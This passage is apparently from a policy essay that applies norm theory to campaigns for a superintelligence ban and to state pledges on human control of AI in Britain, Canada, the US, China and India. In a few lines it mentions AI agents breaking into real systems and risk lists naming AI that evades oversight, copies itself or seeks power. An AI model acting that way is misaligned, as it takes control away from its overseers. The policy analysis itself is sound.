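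The Labour MP Alex Sobel then introduced a bill for an outright ban on 8 September. ControlAI had drafted the text, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that the signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. This letter is much better evidence of support for a ban than the 125 signatures.

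The government said the bill was not the right approach. Parliament rarely gives such bills enough time to become law, and ministers had told the Lords in July that they were planning a "regulation for growth Bill" (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Less than two weeks after refusing the ban, Miliband told the Security Council that the executives' warnings were right. Britain has accepted much of the campaigners' account of the danger but very little of their proposed remedy.

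Ministers, not backbenchers, negotiate treaties, so access to them may explain some of this. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with roughly one for ControlAI. At the science and technology department, Google and DeepMind alone had 37 meetings, more than the 28 for all non-industry voices combined. Ministers have good reasons to meet large employers, so the figures do not prove undue influence.

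The Canadian campaign, under way by mid-2026, has a clearer demand. Supporters of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* want Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime that would prohibit superintelligence internationally. ControlAI says it briefed more than 120 MPs and senators in just over nine months and that more than 30 lawmakers support the campaign. However, one Bloc Québécois MP signed on behalf of the party's MPs, who numbered 22 after the 2025 election, and the campaign's page names only a dozen other people. They include Liberals, Conservatives and two former environment ministers, Steven Guilbeault and Jonathan Wilkinson.

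In June the Canadian government published an AI strategy. Citizen Lab's *Canada Finally Has a National AI Strategy. Experts Hate It* (2026) reports that the lawyer Cynthia Khoo criticised the strategy for paying little attention to regulation. In September Prime Minister Mark Carney was nonetheless among the first to join the leaders' call for human control. ControlAI's briefings may have made that decision easier, but the text he signed contains no prohibition, and the summer's breaches had given every leader a reason to sign.

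Pallas's model fits this campaign better than the original boomerang does, because nobody in Ottawa or London asked ControlAI for help against their own government. The fit is still inexact, because ControlAI went to parliaments without first trying and failing at the UN, and it recruits legislators far more than local activists. British subscribers to its mailing list sent more than 10,000 emails to politicians, and lgonza credited those emails with perhaps five to ten signatures.

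Pallas also warned that inverse campaigns appear to represent local people but are much less accountable to them. Elected politicians answer to voters, which reduces the problem here. However, the same organisation wrote the statement, briefed the politicians, drafted the British bill and published the letter supporting it, so the agreement among the campaign's supporters is less independent than it looks. If the campaign succeeded in both countries, Burnham and Carney would take its demand to the G20 or the UN, where they would still face the United States and China.

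### Pressure that might still reach them

Europe has the most commercial leverage. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover and can require it to withdraw a dangerous model from the market. American companies would be reluctant to give up European customers. But the law covers models that companies offer in Europe, not those they keep for their own use at home, and the EU would have to expect retaliation from Washington, which already treats European technology rules as a trade dispute.

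The supply of chips looks more promising in theory, because it depends on Japanese equipment and Taiwanese factories as well as on the Dutch company ASML. The United States has shown that such a chokepoint works by getting the Dutch government to withhold ASML's best machines from China since 2019, but in that case a great power was using a smaller state to slow down its rival. Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands could use the chokepoint against the United States only by defying the country that guarantees their security.

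Allied governments are better placed to persuade than to punish. Britain can set the agenda of the G20, and it can offer American agencies useful expertise in testing models. That offer may get the United States to cooperate on evaluations, but it gives the country no reason to stop building models.

Companies are more vulnerable to pressure than the governments that protect them, and a campaign against a company bypasses Trump's refusal, since Anthropic or OpenAI could accept outside inspection without a treaty. Such a campaign achieves less if one company gives in and its competitors do not. Chinese companies are harder to reach this way because they give many models away, and a foreign government cannot threaten sales of a free product.

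### Great powers that changed course

The strongest argument that the boomerang fails here holds even if the campaigns are strong. The pattern needs an outsider that can make refusing worse for a government than complying, and the United States and China are the states that activists elsewhere have usually turned to, or feared, in that role. Both governments believe AI will decide which of them is stronger, so complying looks extremely damaging to them. Trump's supporters also like him to defy the UN. A ban on superintelligence needs both governments to accept it at about the same time.

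Even a legal victory may not change what great powers do. E-IR cites the World Court's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons as a success for a campaign that had gained little support in Britain and the United States. The article credits the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, but that group did not exist until 2007. An earlier coalition, the World Court Project, had lobbied for the case. The Court found the threat or use of nuclear weapons *generally* unlawful but could not decide whether it would be unlawful for a state whose survival was at stake, and every nuclear-armed state kept its weapons.

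Great powers have sometimes changed course under outside pressure. In 1947 the NAACP, the leading Black civil rights organisation in the United States, petitioned the UN about racial discrimination at home. American delegates blocked UN action, but the Soviet Union used American discrimination in its propaganda, and American diplomats worried about the effect in Asia and Africa. In 1952 the Justice Department told the Supreme Court, in the school segregation cases, that discrimination was damaging the country's foreign relations. The Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954. Black Americans' lawsuits and protests were the main cause of the change, but concern about opinion abroad gave the federal government a reason to support them.

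That reason came from rivalry, which pessimists treat only as an obstacle. Washington and Beijing are again competing for other countries' loyalty, and both offered access to their AI at the Security Council. Countries that buy AI could demand evidence of safety along with that access. The comparison is weaker for prohibitions, because segregation contradicted the United States' stated values, whereas no American government has promised not to build superintelligence. Trump did tell the UN that his country would lead on AI safely and responsibly. Campaigners can cite that promise to argue for testing, but it won't get them a ban.

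Australia and New Zealand took France to the World Court in 1973 over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific. France denied that the Court had jurisdiction, but in 1974 it announced that it would move its tests underground, where it continued them until 1996. The concession was easier to make because France could substitute underground tests for atmospheric ones. ControlAI's British statement also offers a substitute, since its signatories praise specialised AI for science and medicine. Whether governments accept it depends on whether specialised systems can deliver most of the military and economic advantage that governments expect from general ones. The AI companies are investing on the assumption that specialised systems cannot.

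Whaling is the most encouraging precedent for campaigners. Bloomfield recounts how environmentalists turned the United States and Australia, both major whaling states, against whaling from the 1960s onwards. Changing the rules of the International Whaling Commission required a three-quarters majority, so opponents of whaling recruited new members. The commission grew from 17 states in 1979 to 39 in 1982, when it voted for a moratorium. The United States then threatened to cut Japan's access to fish in American waters if it kept objecting to the moratorium. A great power that changes its position can therefore help a campaign by pressuring other states to comply. Unlike the enormous AI industry, however, American whaling was tiny by then.

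All of this suggests that the United States is more likely to accept a prohibition because it fears superintelligence than because other governments disapprove. Sobel makes that kind of argument in PoliticsHome, describing superintelligence as a danger to the country that builds it as much as to everyone else. A witness told a Canadian House of Commons committee that smaller states should prepare a treaty that the United States and China "might sign when the crisis hits". Legro's finding about credible alternatives supports this advice. Canada could start drafting without anyone's permission, and would need to settle the questions that the campaigns have left open, beginning with what the treaty would forbid and how inspectors would verify compliance.

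## State endorsements as tactical concessions

The United States and China have both endorsed international statements on AI risk since 2023. None of these texts bound either country to much, but research on human rights gives some reason not to dismiss them all. Governments have occasionally made promises they considered empty and then struggled to get out of them.

### The spiral model

Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink set out to explain such cases in *The Power of Human Rights* (1999). They extended the boomerang pattern over time. Pressure from abroad gives activists at home more room, the activists send out more evidence, and the evidence brings more pressure. In their spiral model, a government that abuses its citizens passes through up to five phases:

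1. Repression. The government's opponents are too weak or too frightened to stop the abuse. The country leaves this phase only if a transnational network gets enough reliable information out to put it on other governments' agendas.
2. Denial. The government rejects the norm or calls the criticism interference in its internal affairs. This still counts as progress, because a government that felt no pressure would not bother to reply. What happens next depends on how strong the network is and how much the government needs from outsiders.
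3. Tactical concessions. To recover aid or quieten its critics, the government makes cheap gestures, such as releasing a few prisoners. Activists at home use the opening to organise. The government may then give more ground, or it may crack down and return to repression.
4. Prescriptive status. The government ratifies treaties, writes the norm into domestic law, gives victims somewhere to complain, and defends the norm in the same terms to every audience. Abuses may continue.
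5. Rule-consistent behaviour. Officials comply as a matter of routine, and courts punish those who do not.

Governments move out of the third phase mainly through self-entrapment. A leader starts using the language of human rights because it is convenient, perhaps to please a donor. Activists and foreign officials then quote his words whenever the police beat somebody. If he disowned them, he would lose the goodwill he wanted, so he claims that the police acted lawfully or that the case was exceptional. He is now arguing about whether he has obeyed the norm rather than whether it is valid, and his critics can demand evidence. Risse, Ropp and Sikkink expected bargaining to dominate the early phases, genuine argument to matter more in the middle, and institutions and habit to take over at the end.

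Indonesia is one of the book's cases. In November 1991 Indonesian soldiers fired on mourners at a cemetery in East Timor, which Indonesia had occupied since 1975, and a foreign journalist filmed it. The Netherlands, Denmark and Canada suspended aid. In June 1993, days before a UN conference on human rights, President Suharto created a national human rights commission by decree and put a retired general in charge. Few people expected much of it, but it investigated the murder of a labour activist and the storming of an opposition party's headquarters, and contradicted the official account of both.

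Suharto fell in 1998 after a financial crisis wrecked the economy, so the commission deserves only a little of the credit for his fall. Indonesia ratified the UN convention against torture that October. Within a year, militias backed by the Indonesian army had killed more than a thousand people in East Timor before and after the territory's vote on independence. An Indonesian court tried 18 men for these crimes, and no conviction survived appeal.

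Gaps of this kind led Risse, Ropp and Sikkink to revise their model in 2013. In *The Persistent Power of Human Rights*, they asked under what conditions states, companies and other private actors "make the move from commitment to compliance". Their hard cases included the Bush administration's use of torture and China's continuing resistance to pressure over human rights. They distinguished four ways to influence a government: coercion, incentives, persuasion, and help for governments that are willing to comply but unable to. They also listed conditions that affect whether these will work. Democracies comply more readily than autocracies, and a state has to be capable of enforcing its own laws. Compliance is harder when many separate people must change what they do than when a central government can give an order. As in the boomerang pattern, the target must also be vulnerable to outside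 pressure.

Jeffrey Checkel had already raised a related problem in *Why Comply?* (2001), where he asked whether governments obey norms because they have weighed the consequences or because someone has persuaded them. He complained that the spiral model does not explain why officials become open to persuasion only after activists have put pressure on them. He studied how Germany and Ukraine responded to new European norms on citizenship and minorities. Calculation better explained the response in Germany, where institutions and interests were well established. Persuasion explained more in Ukraine, a new state with centralised institutions and many inexperienced officials. Checkel argued that people are easiest to persuade when a problem is new to them, when the discussion is private, and when the persuader belongs to a group they want to join.

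Many ministers are novices on AI, so scientists who brief them in private may change some minds. Persuasion is much harder at a televised summit. The United States and China also look more like Checkel's Germany than his Ukraine, since both have large AI companies and security agencies whose goals are already set.

### Adapting the model to AI

In place of a repression phase, frontier AI has something closer to inattention, because governments start by letting companies build what they like, often without much thought. In the denial phase, governments would then deny that the technology is dangerous or that other countries have any say in it. Trump's speech to the UN in September 2026 fits that description.

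Companies can also break the norm. A government that decides to stop torture gives orders to its own police, but a government that has promised safe AI must pass a law, hire people who can test the models, and enforce the law against some of the country's largest firms. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, points out that a few private companies decide what frontier AI gets built, how quickly and with which safeguards. He adds that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory while opposing specific proposals. Companies can therefore make tactical concessions too, as they may have done with their pledges at Seoul.

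According to Brookings, Trump signed a national security memorandum in June 2026 that ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. The spiral model was designed for cases where a government breaks a norm and outsiders defend it, so it explains little when a company imposes a limit and its own government punishes it.

Elections also weaken self-entrapment. Trump could treat what Joe Biden's government signed as a predecessor's mistake, whereas Suharto, who ruled for three decades, had to answer for his own earlier statements. Democracies keep their human rights promises better than autocracies partly because courts and statutes outlast the politicians who made the promises, but a summit declaration that never becomes law lacks that protection.

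Finally, a breach has to be recognisable. Most people know roughly what torture is, but it is hard to think of anything a government or company could have done in 2024 that would clearly have violated the declaration that states signed at Bletchley Park in 2023.

### The record from Bletchley to Shenzhen

Four summits and two meetings between the American and Chinese presidents produced the main texts and statements to which the model might apply.

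| Occasion | Key wording | Who signed or refused | Obligation | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | The most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | 28 countries and the EU signed, including the United States and China | None | Britain and the United States set up safety institutes; work began on the International AI Safety Report |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers would identify thresholds at which risks become severe without safeguards | 27 countries and the EU signed; China attended but did not | None, only an ambition to have proposals ready for Paris | The safety institutes formed a network; states agreed no thresholds |
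| Paris, February 2025 | AI should be open, inclusive, ethical, safe and trustworthy | About 60 signed, including China and India; the United States and Britain refused | None | Britain and the United States renamed their institutes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Countries should share AI's benefits widely and make it secure and trustworthy | More than 80 countries signed, including the United States and China | None, only voluntary projects | States agreed no red lines |
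| Washington, September 2026 | The two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents | The United States and China | A political promise to set up the channel | The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI | Trump and Xi, by the American account | No known binding commitment | A week later, neither side had explained how it would work |

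The first five rows concern the demand for human control of frontier AI, and the Shenzhen row concerns the demand for limits on autonomous weapons. Nobody at these meetings endorsed a ban on superintelligence.

The Seoul summit came closest to setting a specific red line. The ministers named AI systems that evade human oversight, or that copy themselves without human permission, as a possible source of severe risk. Two months earlier, the scientists of the International Dialogues on AI Safety had proposed forbidding self-copying. But the ministers did not prohibit anything, and the Paris statement contained none of the thresholds they had hoped to propose. If self-entrapment had been working, some minister would have had to explain the omission. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Paris summit a missed opportunity, but there was little further reaction.

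The number of signatories roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while the wording on danger became weaker. Part of the increase arose because Britain had invited a small group and India a very large one. Chesterman recounts a 2024 UN estimate that only the G7 countries had joined all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while a hundred states had joined none. Many more of those states signed at New Delhi, but on a text that committed them to very little.

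The American and Chinese presidents then met twice in two months. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that in Washington in September, Xi urged that AI remain "under human control" while Trump resisted curbs. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the two agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, but made no major breakthrough. Analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. Rivals can want such arrangements without sharing any norm. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 because each feared a misunderstanding, and neither gave up any missiles in exchange.

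In Shenzhen, Xi again called for human control and Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). On 20 November, after returning home, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, as quoted in The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). By 28 November neither government had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

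The word "involved" in the pledge is weak, because it covers even an air-defence operator with ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation. Both armies could probably keep the pledge without changing anything. Biden and Xi had made a narrower but firmer commitment in November 2024, when both governments published a statement that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

### Concession, weak commitment or cheap talk

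A government makes a tactical concession in response to pressure, so an analyst should be able to identify pressure that preceded it and then see the government do roughly the minimum needed to relieve that pressure. A government with a sincere but weak commitment spends money or political effort on the norm even when few people are watching, but gives way when upholding the norm becomes harder or new leaders take power. An endorsement is cheap talk if the government faced no real pressure to make it and makes no effort to uphold it afterwards.

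The most obvious sign that an endorsement constrains a state is follow-up that requires some sacrifice, and the most durable is domestic law. Another sign is the kind of excuse that Finnemore and Sikkink treat as evidence of a norm. The Bush administration's lawyers, for example, wrote long memoranda arguing that waterboarding was not torture. A government that calls the norm itself foolish, by contrast, is not constrained by it. Excuses show only that a norm has some influence, though, and the prisoners in this case still suffered.

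By these signs, Britain's commitment at Bletchley looks sincere but weak. The government held the summit without being forced to by a mass campaign, and it put £100 million into the body that became its safety institute. Labour won the 2024 election with a promise of binding regulation for the companies developing the most powerful models, but two years later its ministers were describing a "regulation for growth Bill" instead. When Britain declined to sign the Paris text, it said the text was too vague about global governance and did too little on national security. This excuse appealed to the norm's own standards, although Britain may simply have been following the United States.

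The United States under Biden looks similar. Two days before the Bletchley summit opened, Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The next president can revoke an executive order, and Trump revoked this one on his first day in office. In Paris his vice president, JD Vance, told the audience that he had not come to talk about AI safety. He was rejecting the norm rather than making an excuse for breaking it. A year later, in New Delhi, the United States signed the declaration while its delegation rejected global governance of AI outright, which makes the signature a clear case of cheap talk.

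The best candidate for a tactical concession comes from September 2026. In a single week, Trump faced the UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach, the leaders' call for human control, and American executives asking the Security Council for rules. Days later he agreed to an incident channel, which required him to give up almost nothing. But Washington had its own reasons to want one. Chesterman noted that by the middle of the year, cybersecurity worries were already starting to change American thinking after Anthropic released its Claude Mythos Preview model.

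In early June Trump had also signed an order that lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model before its release. According to Brookings, the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Either fear of hackers or a wish to placate activists could explain it.

China's record is harder to interpret. It signed at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi but not at Seoul, where the text was most specific. Beijing may avoid wording that could later bind it, or it may have disliked a process led by the United States and its allies. Xi's repeated calls for human control cannot be a response to domestic campaigners, because China allows campaigners so little room. So far, making these calls has not required him to give up anything.

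Many other governments cared more about building their own capacity than about safety. The organisers of the UN's Geneva dialogue in July 2026 received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Brookings reports that governments were the only group to rank building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A minister who wants computing power and training may accept a paragraph on safety in order to get them. That would be a concession of sorts to richer governments rather than to activists.

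For now, the Shenzhen understanding looks like talk without commitment. Bessent announced it while the review conference on autonomous weapons in Geneva was in its last hours. The United States could have used that conference to try to turn the pledge into a rule, but it had proposed only a non-binding document there.

The Pentagon's update of its directive on autonomous weapons may be a better test. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and Trump's June memorandum ordered the update within 90 days. Stricter wording would be real follow-up, while looser wording would count heavily against Bessent's account, regardless of what the presidents told each other.

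The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act gives the demand for human control a basis in law, which comes close to prescriptive status. In 2026 the EU postponed the act's rules for high-risk uses by 16 months, but those rules mainly cover uses of AI in areas such as hiring and credit. The obligations on developers of frontier models are separate, so the delay is better evidence of pressure from European business than of backsliding on the control of frontier AI.

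### From safety to innovation

The summit titles reflect the change in language. Britain hosted an AI Safety Summit, France an AI Action Summit and India an AI Impact Summit. Chesterman writes that many attendees described the Paris summit as a trade show for AI. In the same month as that summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and by June 2025 the American institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. When G7 leaders met in France in June 2026, their texts did not mention the Hiroshima process, their own voluntary framework for advanced AI.

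Later that month, the United States and 34 other nations signed a statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI. They did so at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals. Germany, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and the EU joined the initiative as a result of the summit, and in September leaders from all four signed the call for human control. A government can want both growth and testing without hypocrisy, but governments that can join both efforts within three months have not yet had to choose between them.

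All of this is consistent with the spiral model, because Risse, Ropp and Sikkink allowed for relapses during the phase of tactical concessions. But it counts against self-entrapment, which is supposed to make relapses damaging for the state. The United States signed a warning of catastrophic harm in 2023 and mocked the subject in 2025, with no visible consequences. The conditions in the 2013 revision of the model help explain why, since they include vulnerability to outside pressure and the United States is not very vulnerable. The change of president and the vagueness of the Bletchley text also made the reversal easier.

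Governments began talking about control again in September 2026, after AI agents had broken into real systems. So far, their language has shifted both towards and away from commitment in response to events, rather than moving steadily towards it as the spiral model suggests.

Governments' actions have been steadier than their statements. The renamed American institute agreed in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and it already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024. Under the spiral model, governments would be expected to voice support for a norm years before changing their conduct. In this case, testing continued after official enthusiasm for safety had gone.

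Checkel's distinction suggests why. Officials who dislike the word "safety" still want to know which models can break into a power grid, and that calculation is enough to keep the tests going. Testing therefore depends less on summit language than campaigners might fear. But the same motive limits how much the tests can help their cause, because a government that tests models for its own security can learn that one is dangerous and want to be the first to use it.

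## How China and other non-Western states adapt and contest AI safety norms

The spiral model measures how close a government has come to a norm whose content others have already fixed. But governments often change a norm as they adopt it, and non-Western governments have had plenty of reason to change this one. Officials in Beijing, New Delhi and Nairobi agree that people should control AI, but disagree about who should check that they do and what poorer countries should get in return.

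### Norm localization

In norm localization, local actors reshape a foreign norm to fit local beliefs and interests. The political scientist Amitav Acharya, in *How Ideas Spread* (2004), took the idea from historians of Southeast Asia. They had argued that the region's early rulers sought out Hindu ideas of kingship because a link to a universal sovereign raised their standing. The rulers also kept the older belief that a king had innate spiritual energy. Acharya thought his colleagues paid too much attention to the foreign campaigners who promote norms and too little to the local people who choose which ones to adopt.

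Local actors can frame a foreign norm in terms their audience already values, graft it onto a local norm that makes a similar demand, or prune the parts that do not fit. Acharya expects this to work under four conditions:

1. Local norms remain strong, although people find some of them inadequate for a new problem.
2. Credible local advocates take up the idea, and nobody sees them as stooges of foreigners.
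3. The foreign norm has something in common with a local one, and can lose some parts without losing its core.
4. Adopting it wins wider recognition for local norms.

Local actors resist a foreign norm if they see it only as a threat to their own norms. If many already think a local practice is wrong, the foreign norm may displace it. Foot-binding ended in China partly because Chinese reformers already wanted to improve women's status, whereas a campaign against female circumcision in Kenya failed in the 1930s because nationalists saw the practice as part of their identity. Acharya thinks most disputes end in localization, which falls between these extremes. Displacement may follow much later, once people are used to the new idea.

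His main case began in the late 1980s, when Soviet, Canadian and Australian leaders proposed a security organisation for Asia and the Pacific. Their model was the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe, whose members had accepted binding military obligations and intrusive inspections. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) feared the proposal would threaten its identity, because its members avoided military cooperation, wanted to limit the role of outside powers, and preferred informal consensus to legal rules.

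A network of think tanks from five ASEAN countries then took up the proposal and, with Western scholars, recast it as "cooperative security". They kept the principle that rivals should sit in the same forum but dropped the legal obligations and the link to human rights at home. The ASEAN Regional Forum first met in 1994 on these terms, with no inspections. China and the United States both joined, although they had been wary of the idea.

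A few years later Thailand's foreign minister, Surin Pitsuwan, proposed that ASEAN members should be free to discuss one another's domestic problems when these affected the region. The proposal had a local advocate in Surin, and the Asian financial crisis had just shown why such discussion might help, but it failed because it went against non-interference, ASEAN's most important norm. Campaigners for AI red lines may likewise find that a crisis and a few well-placed allies are not enough.

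### Subsidiarity and contestation

Weaker states also make their own rules. In *Norm Subsidiarity and Regional Orders*, Acharya uses the term "norm subsidiarity" for local actors' creation of rules to protect their autonomy from powerful states that dominate, neglect or abuse them. His main example is the 1955 Bandung conference, where Jawaharlal Nehru and other Asian and African leaders tried to establish a norm against joining the great powers' Cold War alliances.

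Poorer countries can complain of both domination and neglect on AI. According to Brookings, the UN's scientific panel found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 per cent. Many poorer countries also had no part in the main international AI initiatives.

Contestation is open dispute about a norm. Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and Lesch (2017), in *Unlocking the agency of the governed*, distinguish disputes about how a norm applies from disputes about whether it is valid. Brazil and other countries that wanted cheap AIDS drugs mostly disputed how the norm applied. They accepted patents on medicines but wanted wider exceptions for health emergencies, and they eventually changed how governments interpret the patent rules. If they had argued that nobody should be able to patent a medicine, they would have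 been contesting the norm's validity.

The political scientist Antje Wiener thinks disputes over a norm can make it more legitimate, because governments that argue over a rule may come to accept it as their own, though they need an institution in which to argue. In *Things we lost in the fire* (2013), Deitelhoff and Zimmermann argue that disputes over how to apply a norm leave it intact, while a long dispute over its validity often weakens it.

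Ten years later, Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023), in *International Norm Disputes*, confirmed the pattern but added that disputes over application are harmless only if they do not become permanent. In their recent cases, governments turned against a norm itself when they thought the institution behind it was unfair, while in their historical cases the power of the challengers mattered more. Several African governments that had welcomed the International Criminal Court later attacked its legitimacy, complaining that it prosecuted almost only Africans, and Burundi left in 2017.

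If the same holds for AI, governments that had no part in writing the rules are the most likely to reject them outright. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the kind of forum Wiener has in mind, since every member state can attend. But according to Brookings, its current mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

### What China keeps, adds and drops

China set out its position in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. It called for testing based on levels of risk and for AI to remain under human control at all times. ChinaTalk's *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* notes that this language mirrored British and American proposals. China also made demands that Britain and the United States had not, calling for respect for national sovereignty and for every country's equal right to develop AI, whatever its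 political system. It condemned "technological monopolies" and "unilateral coercive measures", which chiefly means American limits on chip exports.

The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a Chinese standards committee issued in September 2024 and revised a year later, is more technical. It lists the possibility that AI systems might one day copy themselves, seek power and try to take control from people. Compliance is voluntary, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that catastrophic risk has entered Chinese policy mainly through non-binding documents, while China's binding AI rules, the first in any country, concentrate on what chatbots and other services tell the public. This may be changing, since participants in a Brookings dialogue in July 2026 observed that the risk categories used in international safety reports now appear in Chinese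 AI law as well.

The red lines that Chinese and Western scientists proposed in Beijing in March 2024 are a useful baseline because the Chinese signatories worked within the same political system as China's officials.

| Element | Scientists' statement | Chinese government policy |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | No AI system may copy or improve itself without human approval | Kept as a principle; self-copying is a listed risk but not a forbidden act |
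| Registration | Governments register the largest models and training runs | Partly kept; companies file public services with regulators, who look mainly at content |
| Outside checks | An international audit of each country's rules, with access to world markets at stake | Dropped |
| Access | Broad sharing of benefits, with limits on the most dangerous technologies | Expanded into an equal right to develop AI |
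| Sovereignty | Not mentioned | Added |

At home, Chinese officials invite companies, universities and social organisations to take part in AI governance, but they give no independent group the power to examine a model or publish criticism of a regulator.

The scientists are the kind of local advocates that Acharya describes. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who has taken part in their dialogues, chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance. In July 2025 the scientists met in Shanghai and asked governments for red lines that outsiders could verify. That week, Premier Li Qiang launched a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan in the same city. The plan covers safety, infrastructure and data but contains no red lines.

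China dropped the audit that the scientists' version of the norm had included, but no other government had accepted one either. The Bletchley declaration did not include inspections, and the leaders who signed the September 2026 call asked UN members only to "explore" an institution that could enable verification.

Human control may also mean something different in Chinese policy. Chinese officials have long used the word for "controllable" to describe technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers, so a "controllable" AI system may be one that stays under human control, one that the US government cannot switch off, or both.

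### Borrowed, home-grown or for show

If China localized a foreign norm, the idea should appear abroad first and Chinese practice should change afterward. If Chinese officials developed the norm themselves, it should appear in their policies before the foreign campaigns began. If they support it for diplomatic advantage, their promises to other countries should go further than what they require at home.

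China's norm of human control over AI seems to have developed largely at home. In its 2017 AI plan, the State Council called for research on safety supervision and on robots turning against people. In 2021, two years before the Bletchley summit, a government committee issued ethical norms that required AI to remain under human control and gave people the right to suspend an AI system at any time. Zhang (2025), in *Different fields, different appropriateness?*, finds that Chinese people working on security, technology and diplomacy form separate views of proper AI governance, and that these groups compete to shape the national position. Foreign ideas may still have had an influence, since Chinese experts had followed debates on AI ethics elsewhere for years.

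The case for localization is stronger for particular dangers. Self-copying and power-seeking appeared in the Chinese framework six months after the scientists put them on their list in Beijing. The timing suggests that the list influenced the framework, although its drafters could have found both ideas in published research.

Diplomatic advantage best explains the clauses on monopolies and equal rights, though China may also be sincere about them, since it wants the chips. An article in the state newspaper China Daily describes the Initiative and the action plan as addressed to an international audience, while the main policy at home is "AI+", an order to spread AI through the whole economy. *China's Approach to International AI Governance* (Wang, 2025) contrasts China's active role today as a "norm-shaper" with its acceptance of existing rules when it joined the World Trade Organization.

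### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's largest institutional proposal is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Li proposed in 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, had signed by the end of the month (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). In November a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that WAICO had 38 founding members and that China had ratified the agreement (Mchunu, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026).

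The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) will have a council of members that takes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out, as SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) explains. Its aims include safe and ethical AI, but its main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make systems compatible and support open-source software, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). None of these functions involves testing frontier models or forbidding anything. President Xi also offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), an average of 1,000 a year for countries that hold most of the world's population.

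Western observers have tended to play down WAICO. In May, Basu (2026) wrote in *China's Pivot on Global AI* that developing countries had not backed Beijing's new institutions. Two months later, 29 governments signed up to WAICO. Ten of these original signatories were African, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), although speakers at the Brookings dialogue called WAICO an exercise in "optics" with few African participants. Their criticism that it lacks clear commitments was stronger.

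Xi described WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Xi's wording echoes Acharya's concept of subsidiarity, in which weak states protect themselves from strong ones, but China is the second-strongest AI power. A government in Laos or Ethiopia might want protection from Chinese companies as much as from American ones. Basu warns that Chinese language models may censor political content wherever people use them, and that China would probably keep control over the technology it supplies.

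A government can join WAICO without sharing China's views. Kazakhstan's president praised WAICO in Shanghai in July, just after his country had joined the American-led Pax Silica, and he later signed the September call. Basu expects most developing countries to keep dealing with every side. They join mainly to get access to technology, so their membership is weak evidence that they have adopted a Chinese norm or rejected a Western one.

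### India and Singapore

India has reframed AI safety more thoroughly than most countries. The organisers of its February 2026 summit arranged the agenda under three "sutras" (people, planet and progress) and seven working groups called "chakras", only one of which dealt with safe and trusted AI. The government's guidelines of November 2025 list loss of control among the risks of AI, but one of their principles is "innovation over restraint", and the drafters saw no need for a new AI law. They wanted a risk assessment based on evidence of harm in India.

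This fits localization, since India has kept the vocabulary of risk, set up its own safety institute and pruned the binding obligations. The demand for local evidence suits harms such as deepfakes and biased lending, which Indians can already report, but a loss of control over frontier AI would probably start in an American or Chinese laboratory and leave no local evidence until it was too late. Many other states share India's preference. Leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, to which India, China and Russia all belong, have agreed to uphold "a balance between development and security" in regulating AI, as quoted in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*.

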